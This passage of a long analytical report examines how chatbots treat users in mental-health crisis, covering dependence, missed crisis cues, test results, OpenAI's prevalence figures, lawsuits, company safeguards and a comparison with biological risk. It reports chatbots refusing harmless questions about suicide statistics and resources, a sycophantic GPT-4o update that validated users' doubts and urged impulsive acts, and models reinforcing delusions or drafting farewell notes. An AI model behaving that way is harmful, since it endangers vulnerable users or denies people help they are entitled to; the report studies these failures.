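### Reliance that displaces other people

A chatbot is available at any hour and never seems tired of listening. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, says many people feel they would burden others with their struggles, which makes a machine appealing. A chatbot can comfort them, but it becomes dangerous if it replaces the people who could have intervened.

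The evidence that chatbots keep people from confiding in others is largely anecdotal. Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and depressed, but neither they nor her best friend nor her therapist knew how bad it was. Months after her death, the friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. She might have told someone if she hadn't had Harry, but she might equally have told nobody, in which case the chatbot only recorded what she would otherwise have kept to herself.

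Larger studies have the same difficulty. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have chosen to use it more.

Simulations can test how chatbots respond to someone who is becoming attached. In the Nature Medicine test, simulated users who sought to depend on the chatbot received some of the most concerning replies. The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* describes one such user, who has depression and hints that the chatbot is the only one who listens. A good reply would be kind and steer her toward other people. The researchers warn that making a chatbot more empathetic could reduce overtly harmful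 replies but deepen dependence.

### Missed signs of crisis

People in crisis often don't say so directly. They may ask about something practical or present a dangerous habit as self-discipline, and a chatbot that looks only for explicit statements will miss these signs.

Mpathic, a Seattle company, tested six leading models on such conversations in May 2026. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each lasting 10 to 15 turns, and Mpathic ran a separate test on eating disorders. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers when the risk was explicit but struggled when it was subtle. They did worse on eating disorders, where a user may describe symptoms as dieting or fitness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score on suicide, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses.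 AI companies pay Mpathic to help improve their models, so it has an interest in finding problems and in staying on good terms with the companies whose models it tests.

Chatbots also often recognize that users are in distress but fail to refer them to help, according to new research reported in October 2026 in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026). *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) identifies the test used in the research as Scale AI's DistressBench. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognized the user's distress but gave no referral, such as a suicide hotline, in about 35% of test conversations. Voss's headline wrongly presents this figure as a share of chatbots.

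The harm from a missing referral depends on what a good reply would have been, and clinicians disagree about that. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether its models' replies were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A test that counts referrals is easier to score consistently, but a reply may get full marks without having any effect on the user. Platformer notes that people can easily ignore a hotline number.

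### How much newer models have improved

The largest independent test came from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, in August 2026. Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania and ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges checked the conversations for 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of these behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the effects of the other seven are less well understood.

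The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than older models did. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A rate of 36% would still be alarming for a product people use when they are losing touch with reality. Chinese models did worse overall, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*.

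Most of the remaining failures involved practical tasks. Models still helped with stories about suicide when the details suggested the user was writing about himself, and a few helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* reports that helpful and harmful material increasingly appear in the same reply, so a model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the text he asked for. A company that counts only how often its chatbot mentions a hotline would record such a reply as a success.

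Most outside researchers test models through companies' interfaces for programmers, which may lack protections found in the consumer apps. Transluce used special access to compare the two and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their banners with crisis resources. This makes other researchers' results more believable. Transluce couldn't compare the older models because companies had removed them from their apps.

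OpenAI and Anthropic also gave Transluce anonymized patterns from real conversations to make the simulated users more realistic, since a language model may not write the way people in distress do. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of safety tests in general in *Beyond Simulations*, and study 20,000 real conversations instead. Several of them work for Slingshot AI, whose product they studied.

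Researchers choose difficult cases on purpose, so these percentages don't measure how often chatbots fail in everyday use. The University of Oxford warns against reading the Nature Medicine results as estimates of ordinary risk. If a model fails in 10% of hard cases and one conversation in 10,000 is that hard, those failures occur in one conversation in 100,000. To estimate how many people these failures affect, we would also have to know how many users are in trouble.

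### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI published the best-known figures on these harms in October 2025. It wrote detailed guides describing conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance, used them to search real ChatGPT traffic for signs of each, and estimated how common those signs were.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, if ChatGPT has 800 million users |
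|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI gave only the percentages. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the first two headcounts, and the third is calculated the same way. The headcounts rise as ChatGPT gains users, even if the share of users in distress stays the same. With 900 million users, the suicide headcount becomes 1.35 million.

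The three groups overlap, since someone may be both suicidal and unusually attached to ChatGPT. If everyone in the smaller groups also belonged to the largest, the total would be 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people. If nobody belonged to two groups, it would be 0.37%, or about 3 million. The range of 1.2 to 3 million people a week in later commentary therefore runs from the lowest to the highest total possible under OpenAI's percentages. The true total could fall outside that range because the percentages are uncertain.

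OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve. False alarms are a problem here, as they are in screening for biological misuse. Suppose 400 in every million users really show signs of psychosis. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag 360 people correctly and 500 by mistake. The resulting estimate of 860 would be more than twice the true number. The detector can also miss people who hide their symptoms. OpenAI's post explains the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases but doesn't give its detectors' error rates.

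The figures also cover only a single week. Many of the same people probably appear week after week, so multiplying by 52 would greatly overstate the number affected in a year. But the yearly number must be at least as high as any one week's, and it is probably much higher, because different people are in crisis at different times.

### What the chatbot caused

People had suicidal thoughts and delusions long before chatbots existed, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in distress even if it harms none of them. OpenAI's estimates therefore describe the people who use ChatGPT but don't measure how it affected them.

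The number that matters for judging harm is the *attributable share*, the part of an observed harm that would not have happened without the chatbot. If R₁ is the rate of harm among people who use chatbots, and R₀ is the rate the same people would have had without them, then:

attributable share = (R₁ − R₀) / R₁

With invented rates of 12 deaths per 100,000 users and 10 without chatbots, the share of deaths attributed to chatbots would be one-sixth. If the rate without chatbots were 14, the share would be negative, meaning that chatbots saved lives overall. The share could also be zero even if chatbots caused a lot of harm. If a chatbot caused three deaths and prevented three others, the total would not change, but its maker would still have good reason to prevent the three it caused.

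Researchers can observe how often chatbot users come to harm (R₁), but not how often the same people would have come to harm without chatbots (R₀). Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. Individual cases are even harder to judge. TIME notes that some people who developed delusions after heavy chatbot use had no earlier diagnosis, but clinicians caution that they may have had undetected risk factors.

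A randomized trial would be the best way to estimate the share. Researchers couldn't ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot they expected to do harm. But they could recruit adults who rarely use chatbots, offer a random half free access and encouragement to use one, and compare the two groups' health records a year later. The difference would show the effect on people who used a chatbot because of the offer, and they may not resemble people who already use chatbots heavily.

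A trial would need about 4.3 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 12 suicides per 100,000 people a year. For a more common outcome, such as emergency psychiatric visits, detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% would take about 43,000 people in each group, which is expensive but possible.

A company could do something similar with much less effort. It could introduce a new safeguard for users in distress to a random half of its users first and, with their consent, compare the two groups' health records over the following months. This would measure only the harm that the safeguard prevents, not all the harm from the chatbot. That part is arguably more useful to know than the total, because the company can do something about it.

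### Users who benefit

Any estimate of net harm must also count the people chatbots help. Professional care is scarce. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a global median of 13 mental-health workers per 100,000 people. Hawaii Public Radio reports a survey in which three in ten American adults said they use digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. Without a chatbot, many people may get no help at all.

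The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots designed for treatment. In a 2025 trial, researchers at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults to use a therapy chatbot called Therabot or join a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety had improved more among the Therabot users. But the researchers built Therabot for treatment and monitored its conversations, so the trial is weak evidence about people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot without monitoring. A waiting list is also a weak comparison.

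Support for ordinary chatbots rests more on professional opinion. Wright thinks the technology can help some people who are struggling. Zainab Iftikhar's team at Brown University found that chatbots acting as counselors often broke professional ethical standards, but she still believes that AI could make care cheaper and easier to get, according to Brown University's *New study* (2025). Her view carries some weight because she has studied the failures closely, but it is a judgment about what chatbots could do, not a measured result.

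People who benefit are also less visible. Someone who feels better after talking to a chatbot has no reason to sue, and reporters rarely hear about crises that didn't happen. Public cases are therefore a poor guide to whether chatbots do more harm than good, though they may be useful for learning what can go wrong.

### The lawsuits

Most of what the public knows about individual cases comes from families who are suing, and their complaints present only one side. Megan Garcia brought the first widely known case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, died. She sued Google and Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. She alleged that Sewell had become deeply attached to one of the characters and that the product was dangerous to children. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that most of her claims were strong enough to proceed, but did not decide whether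 they were true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco County Superior Court on August 26, 2025. Their central allegation, according to IBTimes UK, is that GPT-4o coached their son Adam toward suicide. In November the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits, which accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market. Other complaints concern the deaths of Zane Shamblin, Austin Gordon and Stein-Erik Soelberg. Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to validate his paranoid beliefs about her. If the allegations in that case are right, a chatbot's agreement with its user can also harm people who never used it.

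Google faces similar claims over its own chatbot. Digital Trends reported in September 2026 that Google and OpenAI were denying the families' allegations. GPT-4o did badly in several of the independent tests, which gives some support to one part of the families' case. But simulations in which a model reinforces delusions can't establish what it did to a particular person, and the transcripts can't show what that person would have done without it.

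States have also begun to sue. Florida has sued OpenAI, and Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, alleging that some of its bots falsely presented themselves as licensed medical professionals. Digital Health Insights describes a Character.AI bot called "Licensed CBT Therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioral therapy) that had logged nearly 46 million interactions. Pennsylvania's claim may be easier to prove than a family's, because a state can show that a bot claimed to have a license without showing that it caused a death.

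## What AI companies do to protect users in distress

When a user seems to be in crisis, a chatbot has to notice the signs, judge how serious they are, respond, and help the person reach someone who can do more. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compared what Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had made public about this by February 2026. They wrote the survey for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies. All but DeepSeek had some public policy on suicide and self-harm, but the companies were less consistent in explaining how they detect a crisis or check that their response works.

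### Noticing the signs

All the companies in the survey have filters that react to worrying words or phrases in a single message. Anthropic also runs a classifier over conversations on Claude.ai. According to Anthropic's written protocol, it flags users who may be thinking about suicide, people asking how to help someone else, and fiction that centers on suicide or self-harm. Any of these brings up a banner with crisis services. A novelist can easily ignore a banner, so Anthropic can tolerate many false alarms. A company needs much better evidence if it wants to alert a user's family.

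Signs of distress may also be spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own tests, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy is important because a mistake in a note could change how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation. The notes also take away some of users' privacy, because OpenAI keeps a record of a very private moment.

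### Judging how serious they are

Clinicians often use a structured scale that runs from wishing to be dead to making plans and preparing to act. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that the strongest predictor of suicide is past behavior, especially earlier attempts, and most chatbots have no access to that history. A person can also move toward crisis and back within a single conversation.

Even experts predict suicide poorly. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If a chatbot could identify high-risk people as well as a clinician can, and its maker alerted someone each time, at least 96 of every hundred alerts would concern people who would not have died by suicide in that period. Many of them would still need help,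 but some would be harmed by an intervention they didn't want. This is a good reason to offer mild help, such as a hotline number, very widely and to save intrusive measures for the clearest cases.

Chatbots have refused some low-risk questions about suicide and answered more dangerous ones. In a 2025 RAND study that the survey describes, three leading chatbots mostly handled the safest and most dangerous questions consistently but varied on those in between. Gemini declined to give the annual number of suicides in the United States, and ChatGPT declined to name good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Yet ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions that the researchers considered much more dangerous.

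In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was. The next month it announced that it would pass conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's tests had found that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

### Continuing or ending the conversation

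A chatbot that ends the conversation at the first mention of suicide can't give a harmful reply afterward. But it may leave a user alone when they most need help, and they may conclude that telling anyone was a mistake. If the chatbot continues, it may comfort them and persuade them to call a friend, or it may gradually start agreeing that their situation is hopeless.

AI companies respond to users in distress in different ways. According to the survey, when a message was very likely to be about self-harm, Google's policy was for Gemini to redirect the user to crisis resources and not continue the conversation. OpenAI has ChatGPT offer hotline numbers along with "grounding" exercises, such as naming things the user can see. Anthropic wants Claude to stay supportive while encouraging the user to contact other people.

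Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis may itself cause harm. They note that the way a clinician makes a referral matters as much as the referral, and they distinguish telling someone to call a hotline from making a safety plan, which lists the person's own warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. They cite a 2025 study in which few of six leading models consistently kept the conversation open. In another study, an open-weight model became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of suicide risk, the opposite of what clinicians recommend.

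Continuing the conversation can also be dangerous, because protections can weaken over a long chat and a chatbot's memory can carry a delusion into the next one. With a suicidal user, the most sensible policy is probably to refuse the dangerous part of a request and keep talking about everything else, as OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do. This policy is less clearly right for someone who has spent hours building a delusion, because more conversation may be what he needs least. The chatbot can still disagree kindly and suggest that he take a break or talk to someone he knows.

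Nobody can say with much confidence which of these policies saves more lives. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists measuring "outcomes that actually matter" among the problems companies still face.

OpenAI has chosen to be stricter about violence against others. Mediafax's *OpenAI va limita accesul adolescenților la informații despre arme pe ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026 the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that accounts might be temporarily suspended after several such conversations. Cutting users off is easier to defend when other people's lives may be at risk, but someone fixated on violence may also be in crisis.

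### Bringing in another person

The simplest way to involve a person is to show the user how to reach one. Anthropic said in December 2025 that the banner on Claude.ai uses a directory from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. Clinicians prefer a "warm handoff", in which they put the patient directly in touch with the next source of care. Research has found this significantly more effective than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to a person or referred them to the police.

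OpenAI said in 2025 that it didn't report self-harm to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private, though it might report an imminent threat to others. There are also clinical reasons not to involve the police. Some people avoid hotlines because they fear being hospitalized against their will, and an emergency police visit can be dangerous for members of some minorities. If users thought a chatbot might call the police, some would probably stop confiding in it, and the company would lose its chance to help them.

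Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name another adult whom OpenAI may alert about a risk of self-harm (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The chosen person has a week to accept. If OpenAI's automated systems later detect a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that self-harm came up, with advice on how to talk about it. The message doesn't include any of the user's chat.

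This is a reasonable compromise between privacy and safety. Human review should reduce false alarms, and the warning gives users a chance to reach out themselves. But an hour may be too long in an emergency, and the feature helps only people who have already set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that setup may be difficult for someone in crisis. Someone who hides a crisis from everyone, as Sophie Rottenberg did, might never name a contact. OpenAI's announcement gives no estimate of how many people will use the feature or how often alerts will be wrong.

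### Teenagers

Companies can protect teenagers more strictly than adults only if they know which users are teenagers. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about signs of acute distress. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages and placing extra restrictions on accounts that seem to belong to minors, according to Tabletowo's *Nowe ograniczenie w ChatGPT. OpenAI wreszcie bierze na siebie odpowiedzialność?*. It launched a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026.

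Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, tested ChatGPT before and after that launch with more than 4,000 prompts. Its researchers used new teen accounts linked to parents to discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and none of these conversations triggered an alert. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reports that ChatGPT failed to direct teenagers to appropriate help in more than a quarter of the situations where experts thought it should. Common Sense Media recommended limiting ChatGPT to adults until OpenAI fixed the problems.

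OpenAI disputes the findings. In WHYY's *Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses ‘unacceptable risk’ to youth safety*, the company suggests that the researchers may have run their tests before all the parental controls were active. The researchers eventually triggered alerts from older accounts with weeks of relevant conversations. That fits OpenAI's explanation, but it would also fit a system that needs a long history before it reacts. Either way, a parent who had just linked the accounts would have had no warning during that hour.

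The researchers also found that ChatGPT couldn't reliably estimate users' ages, and OpenAI has since said it improved these estimates. A company could determine ages more reliably by asking everyone for identification, but all its users would then give up some privacy to protect a minority of them.

Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over and to confirm this when they sign up. It disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. The rule depends heavily on teenagers telling the truth, so how Claude treats those who get in still matters. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. When testers signaled a crisis, Claude offered crisis resources and kept doing so even when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

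### Making chatbots less agreeable

All of these measures start once someone shows signs of distress. Companies also try to make their models less sycophantic with everyone, but training can easily have the opposite effect, as OpenAI learned in 2025. It trained an update to GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes probably weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

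OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they could easily miss harm to ordinary users. The review did not yet include OpenAI's research on emotional reliance.

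Anthropic tested its models for sycophancy and encouraging delusions by having one Claude model simulate long conversations with others. Its 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on both. In a harder test, the models had to continue older, real conversations that might already have become sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, though this could feel excessive to users. Opus 4.5's contrasting results on the two tests show that a single sycophancy score can be misleading. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship guidance.

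### The companies' before-and-after figures

The most detailed published figures concern OpenAI's update to GPT-5 on October 3, 2025. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing example replies, rating ChatGPT's answers or advising on its approach. OpenAI measured the results in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Acceptable replies on automated tests, August to October version of GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use |
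|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% to 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 42% | About 80% |

The automated tests show the largest improvement. For psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, whereas clinicians found a drop of only 39%. Both figures could be right, because the two comparisons used different older models. But OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models were handling badly, which guaranteed a low starting score, and it used its own models for the grading. The clinicians' figures are more believable, though OpenAI recruited the clinicians and chose what to publish.

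OpenAI reported in May 2026 that safe replies had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it didn't give the starting rate, so readers can't work out how many replies were still unsafe. An improvement from 40% to 60% and one from 60% to 90% would both fit, and the first would leave four times as many unsafe replies.

Anthropic published the rates at which its models responded appropriately in conversations about suicide and self-harm. In longer conversations, the rate rose from 56% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 86% for Opus 4.5. When the models had to take over real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, it rose from 36% to 91%. For single messages with a clear risk, it rose from 97.2% to 98.6%. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on these subjects, so the improvement doesn't seem to have brought many needless refusals. Anthropic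 ran these tests without the standing instructions that Claude.ai gives the model, so the results don't show exactly what users would experience.

Both companies tested their own products, but Transluce's independent simulations also found that newer models were much safer. This makes the general trend more credible than any one of these numbers.

### Whether harm to users can stop a release

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company where harm to users can stop a release. After the sycophancy episode, it committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment. Its standard tests for new models now also cover emotional reliance. But OpenAI hasn't published a score that a model must reach, and outsiders can't tell when it has broken the commitment.

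The commitment is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which governs biological risk. The framework's April 2025 version covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked most closely, a danger must also be new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. No category covers users' well-being. OpenAI says that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms, and that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention.

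The same revision dropped persuasion from the dangers the framework addresses. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness that December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned the effect of models on mental health. But the job listing still described the framework in terms of severe harm, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’*. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since at least August 2026, so what it covers could change.

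Anthropic publishes its test results and its protocol for users at risk of suicide, but neither the protocol nor the December 2025 post includes a rule that a bad result will delay a model's release. Its Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks. Anthropic may well hold back a model that does badly with suicidal users, but it hasn't publicly committed to doing so.

The other companies disclose less. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) finds that Google's technical documents describe tests for child safety and harmful content, while xAI's risk policy concentrates on large-scale harm and gives little detail about individual users. Meta offers developers a safety model that can block content about self-harm, but developers decide whether to turn such protections on, according to the survey by Saltz and Leibowicz. DeepSeek had no public safety framework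 as of December 2025. Neither study identifies a rule at any of these four companies under which harm to a user in crisis would stop a release. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* also found no person or board named as accountable for responsible AI on the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek.

The table compares this work with the companies' efforts against biological misuse.

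| | Users in distress | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Written threshold | OpenAI and Anthropic publish test scores but no pass mark; the two studies identify none at Google, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe dangerous levels of ability in words, mostly without fixed scores |
| Power to delay release | OpenAI has promised to block launches over harmful behavior; no equivalent public rule identified at the others | OpenAI and Google DeepMind require adequate safeguards before release; Anthropic's policy calls for stronger protections but no longer commits it to pause |
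| Outside testing | Transluce and Common Sense Media, mostly on models already available to the public | SecureBio, the UK AI Security Institute and others, on some models before release |
| Published results | Before-and-after scores from OpenAI and Anthropic; nothing on what later happened to users | Scores on biology tests, trials with people and some error rates for classifiers; dangerous details withheld |
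| Staffing and spending | More than 170 clinicians have advised OpenAI; number of crisis reviewers and total budget not disclosed | A $50,000 OpenAI bounty and the computing cost of some Anthropic classifiers; total staff and budget not disclosed |

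## Comparing a rare catastrophe with frequent harm

In May 2026, the essay *The other half of AI safety* criticized AI companies for applying different standards to the two dangers. Their chatbots refuse requests for help with weapons outright, but respond to signs of a mental crisis by redirecting the user, such as to a hotline.

The complaint predates the essay. In *The Banal Evil of AI Safety* (2025), the well-known machine-learning researcher Ben Recht called it "unforgivable" that AI safety developers are blind to what harm might mean. According to the podcasters Haimes and Krawczuk, in *AI Safety for Who?*, one of his examples was that merely discussing proteins with Claude could trigger Anthropic's biology safeguards.

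The complaint is only partly right about what chatbots do, because they also block the most dangerous requests about suicide. Ryan McBain's team asked chatbots 30 questions on the subject, and he told the Harvard Gazette that the chatbots "uniformly" did not answer the very high-risk ones.

One reply to the complaint is that a flat refusal is enough for an attacker but may leave a suicidal user worse off. The blogger mehdielamine, in *Unreasonably Dangerous*, asks what a company should do about a user who feels hopeless after a breakup, or one who is researching suicide for a novel. A block would turn both away. Dr. Whiteside, a clinician interviewed in Psychiatric Times (2025), wants a chatbot to first work out how urgent the situation is. It would offer to connect someone in acute crisis to 988, the US crisis line, and suggest ways to lower their stress during the call. This is still a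 redirect, but the chatbot would do much more than show a phone number. The essay is right that some redirects do little, even if a block would be worse.

Another reply is that nobody can undo a catastrophe. When a company learns that its chatbot encourages delusions, it can retrain the model, and the better scores of newer models suggest that this works. An epidemic would keep spreading whatever the company did next, so it makes sense to demand more certainty before releasing a model that might help someone start one. But retraining helps only later users and cannot undo a death such as Adam Raine's. A company that fixes problems as they appear is also letting its users find them, which is defensible only if it looks hard for such harm and acts on it quickly.

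Neither reply settles how much effort each danger deserves. That depends partly on how many people each is likely to kill.

### Expected deaths, with invented numbers

The simplest way to compare the two risks is by *expected harm*, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. The numbers here are illustrative, except for the 1.2 million people at risk, which comes from OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

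Suppose that AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of a biological attack that kills 1 million people:

0.1% × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year

In nearly every year the added risk would cause no deaths, but about once in a thousand years it would cause a million.

Now suppose that 0.5% of the 1.2 million users die by suicide each year, and that 5% of those deaths would not have happened without the chatbot (the attributable share):

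1,200,000 × 0.5% × 5% = 300 deaths a year

On these assumptions biology is the larger problem by a factor of more than three. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Biology, expected deaths a year | Users, deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 300 |
| AI adds only 0.01 points to the probability of an attack | 100 | 300 |
| The attack kills 10 million | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1.75% of users at risk die each year | 1,000 | 1,050 |
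| The attributable share is 20% | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| The attributable share is −5% | 1,000 | 300 fewer than without chatbots |

With everything else unchanged, the two risks are equal if the attributable share is one-sixth, or if AI adds 0.03 percentage points to the probability of an attack. Nobody knows either number nearly well enough to say whether it is above or below that value.

The 1.75% death rate is roughly in line with Robert Litman's estimate for people at high risk. OpenAI's detectors may flag people at lower risk than those a clinician would identify, so the true rate could be well below that. But the 1.2 million figure covers only one week.

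In the last row, chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause. A fair comparison that subtracts the lives chatbots save from the deaths they cause among users should also count the lives AI may save in biology by helping researchers develop vaccines faster.

### What forecasters have estimated

Published forecasts can replace the invented numbers for biology. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* described a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting.

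The difference is 1.2 percentage points, or 1,200 expected deaths a year if an epidemic kills 100,000 people. This is a minimum, because epidemics that kill fewer people are not counted.

Most participants thought models wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey therefore implies that the risk has been 1.5% for some time. According to a TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh, the researchers argue that the direction of the results is ominous even if one distrusts the exact figures.

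Later forecasts suggest otherwise. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in connection with the Boston laboratory trial, which began after o3's result. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two groups of forecasters were different, so the comparison is rough. But if good test scores had multiplied the danger by five, one would expect the later group to give a higher number. The first group probably took the test as a sign that AI would soon give people a lot of practical help, and such help was not yet visible.

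After learning that AI had given novices no significant advantage in the trial, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Nine raised their estimates, 26 lowered them and 30 kept them the same. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill and because the forecasts also cover laboratory accidents, which need no attacker. For the same reasons, the median forecast would rise only to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%.

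Forecasters disagreed more than the medians suggest. Before the trial results came out, the middle half of their estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Expertise in virology didn't help much in predicting the trial. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but only about 5% did. Still, the 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, close to everyone else's, so they could be right about the difficulty of laboratory work and still consider a human-caused epidemic a serious possibility.

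#### From a test result to a death toll

A test score can't by itself tell anyone how likely an attack is. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, argues that tests should ask how a model changes a credible path to harm. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research organization GovAI, tries to do this with numbers. He considers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and multiplies six quantities:

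- the number of people with the necessary means
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those whom nobody would catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that the attack would grow into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it did

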